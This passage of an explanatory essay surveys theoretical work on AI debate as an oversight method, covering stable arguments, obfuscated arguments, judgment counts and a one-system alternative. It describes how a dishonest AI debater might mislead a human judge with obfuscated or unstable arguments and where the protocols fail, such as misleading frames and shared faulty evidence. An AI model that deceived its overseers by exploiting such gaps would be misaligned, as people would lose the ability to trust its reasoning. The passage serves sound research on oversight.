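Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest Alice who can answer all her subclaims and divides the question suitably can earn at least a certain average score however Bob plays. For any strategy of a dishonest Alice, some Bob can hold her average score to roughly that amount multiplied by the fraction of her answers that are right. An Alice who trains for the highest score should therefore learn to answer correctly. To make this work, each round is worth more than the one before, so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late can recover what she lost earlier.

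Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but the extra amount is reasonable if each division is small. The proof's limit on his computation includes a factor of *q* × 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. That factor is 128 for two subclaims but more than ten billion for ten, so the division into tens above is an illustration, not a practical plan. The guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong.

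### Stable arguments

The suitable way of dividing a question is one that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a small probability, ε, of being wrong. A division is ρ-stable if the probability that the overall answer changes is then at most ρ × ε. The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on any particular subclaim. (The first version of the paper defined this incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A revision in July 2026 corrected it.)

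For example, Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a drug:

| Alice's claim | Studies that must be wrong to change the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support it | 17 of the 66 | About 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 studies support it | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| A proof with 1,000 steps, all needed | 1 of the 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the first case, doubts about individual studies have only a limited effect on the result. In the others, Bob can cast serious doubt on the whole by raising a small doubt about every part. Alice may then lose even if she is right, because her argument looks the same as an obfuscated one under the rules. A bad argument can still lose without stability, though a good one needs it to win, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

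Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, so training should teach her to look for one. But she may not have one, and mathematical proofs are rarely stable. The researchers suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using their form of debate for the rest. This would work for a question that combines a proof with experimental evidence, but not for a long chain of informal reasoning in which every step matters.

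### How many human judgments a debate needs

*Debate is efficient with your time* gives the most optimistic count of how much a judge must read. For a problem with a million bits of input, the judge reads only about 20 bits. One debater writes out the result of every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. Twenty bits are enough to identify any one of a million steps, and the judge checks only that step. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error, but in an obfuscated argument nobody knows where the error is. The paper leaves open whether the count would stay this low with realistic debaters.

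*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes the need to know where the error is. Alice divides her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that the result is too sensitive to small errors, as it is with 50 studies out of 99. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A person judges the last claim.

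If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug and she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking a false one. If each study's result depends on another 99 claims of the same kind, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the lowest level. Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking a false claim at each of the three levels, so his chance of reaching a false one at the lowest level is at least about 1 in 59. Repeating the debate about 175 times gives a 95% chance of catching Alice, and each repetition takes one human judgment. Unlike the 2025 method, this works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

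The same paper proves that no method can do much better if all it can do with human judgment is ask questions and receive answers. For 95% reliability, the minimum is about 0.9 × ρᵈ judgments, where *d* is the number of levels:

| Division at each of three levels | Claims at the bottom | ρ | Minimum judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 supposedly true | 970,299 | About 3.9 | 53 |
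| Ten parts, all needed | 1,000 | 10 | 900 |

The second argument has far fewer claims but needs about 17 times as many judgments. The proof also allows the judge to see the entire tree of claims and have an honest debater's help, which is at least as good as having a perfect chart. The minimum is still 900 judgments, so the judge would have to check nearly everything.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Their method uses only one system, which proves that it has carried out a computation correctly, while a person spot-checks the human judgments that went into it. Suppose wrong judgments can change the result only if they make up more than 1% of the total. If they have changed it, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether there are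 ten thousand judgments or ten million.

Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. If the result depends on every answer, though, the person judging has to check them all. The method also requires everything except the human judgments to be an exactly specified computation, and few arguments on a chart meet that requirement.

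### What a person with a chart can use

These proofs give a judge a better reason to count entries. Besides crossing them out one at a time, the judge can ask how many would have to fail together to defeat the conclusion. If a quarter would have to fail, about ten random checks will probably find a failed entry when the conclusion is wrong. If only one out of several hundred would have to fail, the judge can ask the debater for a different argument with more independent support.

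A judge could also ask both debaters how likely each entry is to be true and write their estimates beside it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend something similar for experiments with language models. A large disagreement about one entry shows the judge where to look. If the opponent slightly doubts every entry and can't single one out, the argument may be obfuscated, or it may be sound and the opponent bluffing. Either way, the judge shouldn't treat the failure to find a flaw as evidence that the argument is sound.

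When an argument can't be divided into checkable parts, it is safest to call it unproven. A developer deciding whether to rely on an AI system's research can usually do that and ask for more evidence. The judge of an ordinary debate often can't, because they have to pick one of the two answers. A judge with one finished transcript also can't hold the debate another 174 times, so the guarantees are mainly useful to people who train AI systems or design the rules of debates.

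The proofs don't help with misleading frames, because they assume that the division is valid and that a person can easily confirm this. That assumption is wrong in the hospital example. The proofs also assume that each claim has a definite meaning and is short enough to judge, so they don't cover vague descriptions of an enormous ledger.

Finally, they treat the human judgments at the bottom as correct. Suppose all 66 studies of the drug used the same faulty data. The argument still looks stable. Bob's random check will always find a bad study, but a judge who reads it and can't see what is wrong with the data will accept it, as they will the other 65.
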